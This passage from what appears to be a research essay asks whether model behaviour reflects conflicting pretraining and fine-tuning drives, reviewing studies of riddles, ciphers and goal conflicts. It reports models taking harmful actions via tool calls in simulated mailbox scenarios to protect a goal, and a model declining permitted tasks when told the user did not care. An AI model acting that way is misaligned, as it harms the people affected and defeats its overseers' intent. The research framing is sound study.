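Unlike the sum of a prior and a delta, this sum could have failed to predict the model's choices, because Jaipersaud and Creager measured importance and severity without showing the model any of the conflicts. The result is evidence that the model's choices depend on two considerations, but not that it has two motives, because a single judgment can also weigh two considerations, as when the woman compares rent with commuting time.

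Next, they checked whether the model acted on its choice. They inserted each of the two labels as the model's answer, then asked the model to act by calling a software tool. It took the harmful action 98% of the time after the harmful choice and 3% of the time after the refusal. The chance of a harmful action is therefore approximately

0.034 + 0.947 × the chance of choosing harm.

A model that chooses harm 30% of the time should act harmfully about 32% of the time. Letting the two follow-through rates vary with the strength of the model's original preference and the type of conflict barely improved the predictions. The model usually followed an inserted choice even when it would rarely have made that choice itself.

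This looks like a compromise that ends once the model writes its choice. If the losing consideration were still active, we might expect the model to reverse its choices often, especially those that went against a strong preference. However, the model had to act with a single tool call, so it had little chance to do so.

Results differed in freer settings. In 94 of the conflicts, written as short scenarios, the model chose harm 48% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence and 74% when it had to call a tool. In simulated mailboxes, it acted harmfully in 45% of runs when the prompt said that only the harmful action would protect the goal. When the model had to find the relevant messages and work this out, the rate fell to 3%, but 84% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the model usually chose caution.

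Reversals would be easiest to find in the mailbox runs, but Jaipersaud and Creager classified each run by how it ended, so they counted a run as a refusal if the model attempted the harmful action and later refused. The runs might therefore contain conflicts that don't appear in the published rates.

The experiment also doesn't show that one consideration comes from the prior and the other from the delta. The goal comes from the prompt, and the aversion to harm could come from either pretraining or fine-tuning. Researchers would need to present the same conflicts to the base model to see how much fine-tuning changed each consideration.

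An independent assessment in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview contains a better candidate for a preference that persists even when the model acts against it. Eleos AI Research tested the model on tasks that involved writing relentlessly positive corporate prose, which one version of the model had said it did reluctantly. The model wrote the prose without protest when instructed, but declined many of these tasks when told that the user didn't care whether the work got done. It didn't do the same with other mundane work.

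This resembles the person who gets up to make breakfast but would go back to bed if there were nothing else to do. The preference seems to affect what the model does once the instruction no longer outweighs it. But other results from Eleos are a reason for caution, because the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices among harmless tasks. For instance, it didn't choose creative and complex tasks over concrete and simple ones, despite stating a preference for them.

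Even if these are two motives, they don't seem to match the prior and the delta. A base model was probably trained on a great deal of cheerful corporate prose, and there is no obvious reason it would avoid writing more. Both the willingness to follow the instruction and the reluctance to write the prose seem more likely to come from fine-tuning.

### When the right answer is improbable text

The effect that best resembles a pull from pretraining appears in an older paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that language models would do worse when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where its likelihood shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as reversing a list of words and decoding a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet.

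GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. When reversing words, it scored 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that GPT-4 also counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, a less common number.

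McCoy and colleagues' mathematical explanation of such failures doesn't require two drives, although they describe the failures as a conflict between next-word prediction and the task. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer depends on how well it fits the input and on how common it is as text. If the model decodes imperfectly, several answers will seem to fit, and the more common ones will have an advantage.

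A pharmacist reading a smudged prescription faces the same problem. Suppose a rare drug's name is nine times as likely to produce the smudge as a common drug's similar name, but doctors prescribe the common drug 20 times as often. The odds are then 20 to 9 in favour of the common drug, a probability of 69%. The pharmacist will probably guess the common drug, but this doesn't show a desire to dispense it. If the doctor wrote the rare drug's name, a clearer prescription would prevent the error.

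A copying test could help distinguish a decoding error from a pull toward common words. Researchers could give the model the correctly decoded sentence and ask only for a copy. If the mistakes disappeared, uncertainty about the code would explain them. If the model kept replacing unlikely words with common ones, even after showing that it could identify the correct words, that would look more like thrashing.

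Early reasoning models reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more reasoning before giving an unlikely answer. The extra text could reflect an effort to resist a common answer or, equally, a harder decoding problem.

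Newer models can do much better on such tasks. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models together counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a high reasoning setting. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. These totals don't separate common answers from rare ones, so they don't repeat the 2023 comparison, but the models made so few errors with reasoning on that any effect of how common an answer is is probably small there.

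Familiar text can still mislead models that answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered versions. People solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. An earlier paper, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), found that even reasoning models answered altered puzzles with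 the original solution about a fifth of the time.

That test also found that models sometimes gave the old solution without acknowledging that the puzzle had changed. This suggests that they missed the change, rather than that two answers were in conflict. A model would show a clearer sign of conflict if it correctly explained why the cowboy could leave on Monday, then repeatedly answered that his horse was called Friday.

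These effects are more plausible matches for the prior, because base models learn from pretraining which texts are common. But the probability in the Bayesian explanation measures how common an answer is before the model processes the task, whereas the prior in the split is conditioned on the whole prompt, including the coded message. If a base model decoded perfectly, its prior would favour the correct answer, however unusual the sentence.

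McCoy and colleagues also say they don't claim a model calculates the two parts of Bayes' rule separately. They tested models that had been through both stages of training and left the effect of instruction tuning to later work. To learn whether fine-tuning opposes the common answer, researchers would have to run the same tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version.

### Testing where the two sides come from

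A stronger test would control which stage of training produces each side of a conflict. Researchers could invent an arithmetic rule, such as a ◊ b = 2a + b, and train small models from scratch to apply it. They would also train the models to memorize 17 as the answer to one problem, 3 ◊ 4, for which the rule gives 10. Four versions would cover the possible combinations of training stages for the rule and the memorized answer.

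| Stage that teaches the rule | Stage that teaches the answer 17 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |

The researchers would adjust the training until all four models applied the rule equally well to other numbers and gave 17 equally often when they had to answer 3 ◊ 4 immediately. They would then ask each model to show its working, and count how often it calculated 10 but answered 17.

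If the main conflict were between a drive from pretraining and a drive from fine-tuning, this should happen more often when the rule and the wrong answer came from different training stages. If it happened equally often in all four models, a conflict between calculation and memory would explain the results better, regardless of which stage produced each.

The order of training could also matter, since a model may favour whatever it learned last. So when both lessons belong to the same stage, the researchers should train some models on the rule first and others on the wrong answer first. They should also repeat the experiment with next-token prediction in both stages, to separate the effect of the stage from the effect of using rewards.

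Comparing the output probabilities with the base model's would confirm which answer the prior and the delta each favoured. But the researchers would also need to intervene inside the network. In the model that learned 17 in pretraining and the rule in fine-tuning, blocking the supposed correction should restore the base model's preference for 17 without damaging the model's other abilities, while blocking an equally large set of unrelated features should not restore it.

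The researchers could then ask for the answer plus one to test whether the tendency to write 17 was more than a verbal habit. A reply of 11 would suggest a habit of writing 17 in one place, while 18 would suggest that the wrong answer also affected the calculation, as a false belief might. The model would seem more like it had a motive to reach 17 if it changed the rule to 3a + 2b, which makes 17 correct, and kept finding other ways to justify 17 when the researchers corrected it.
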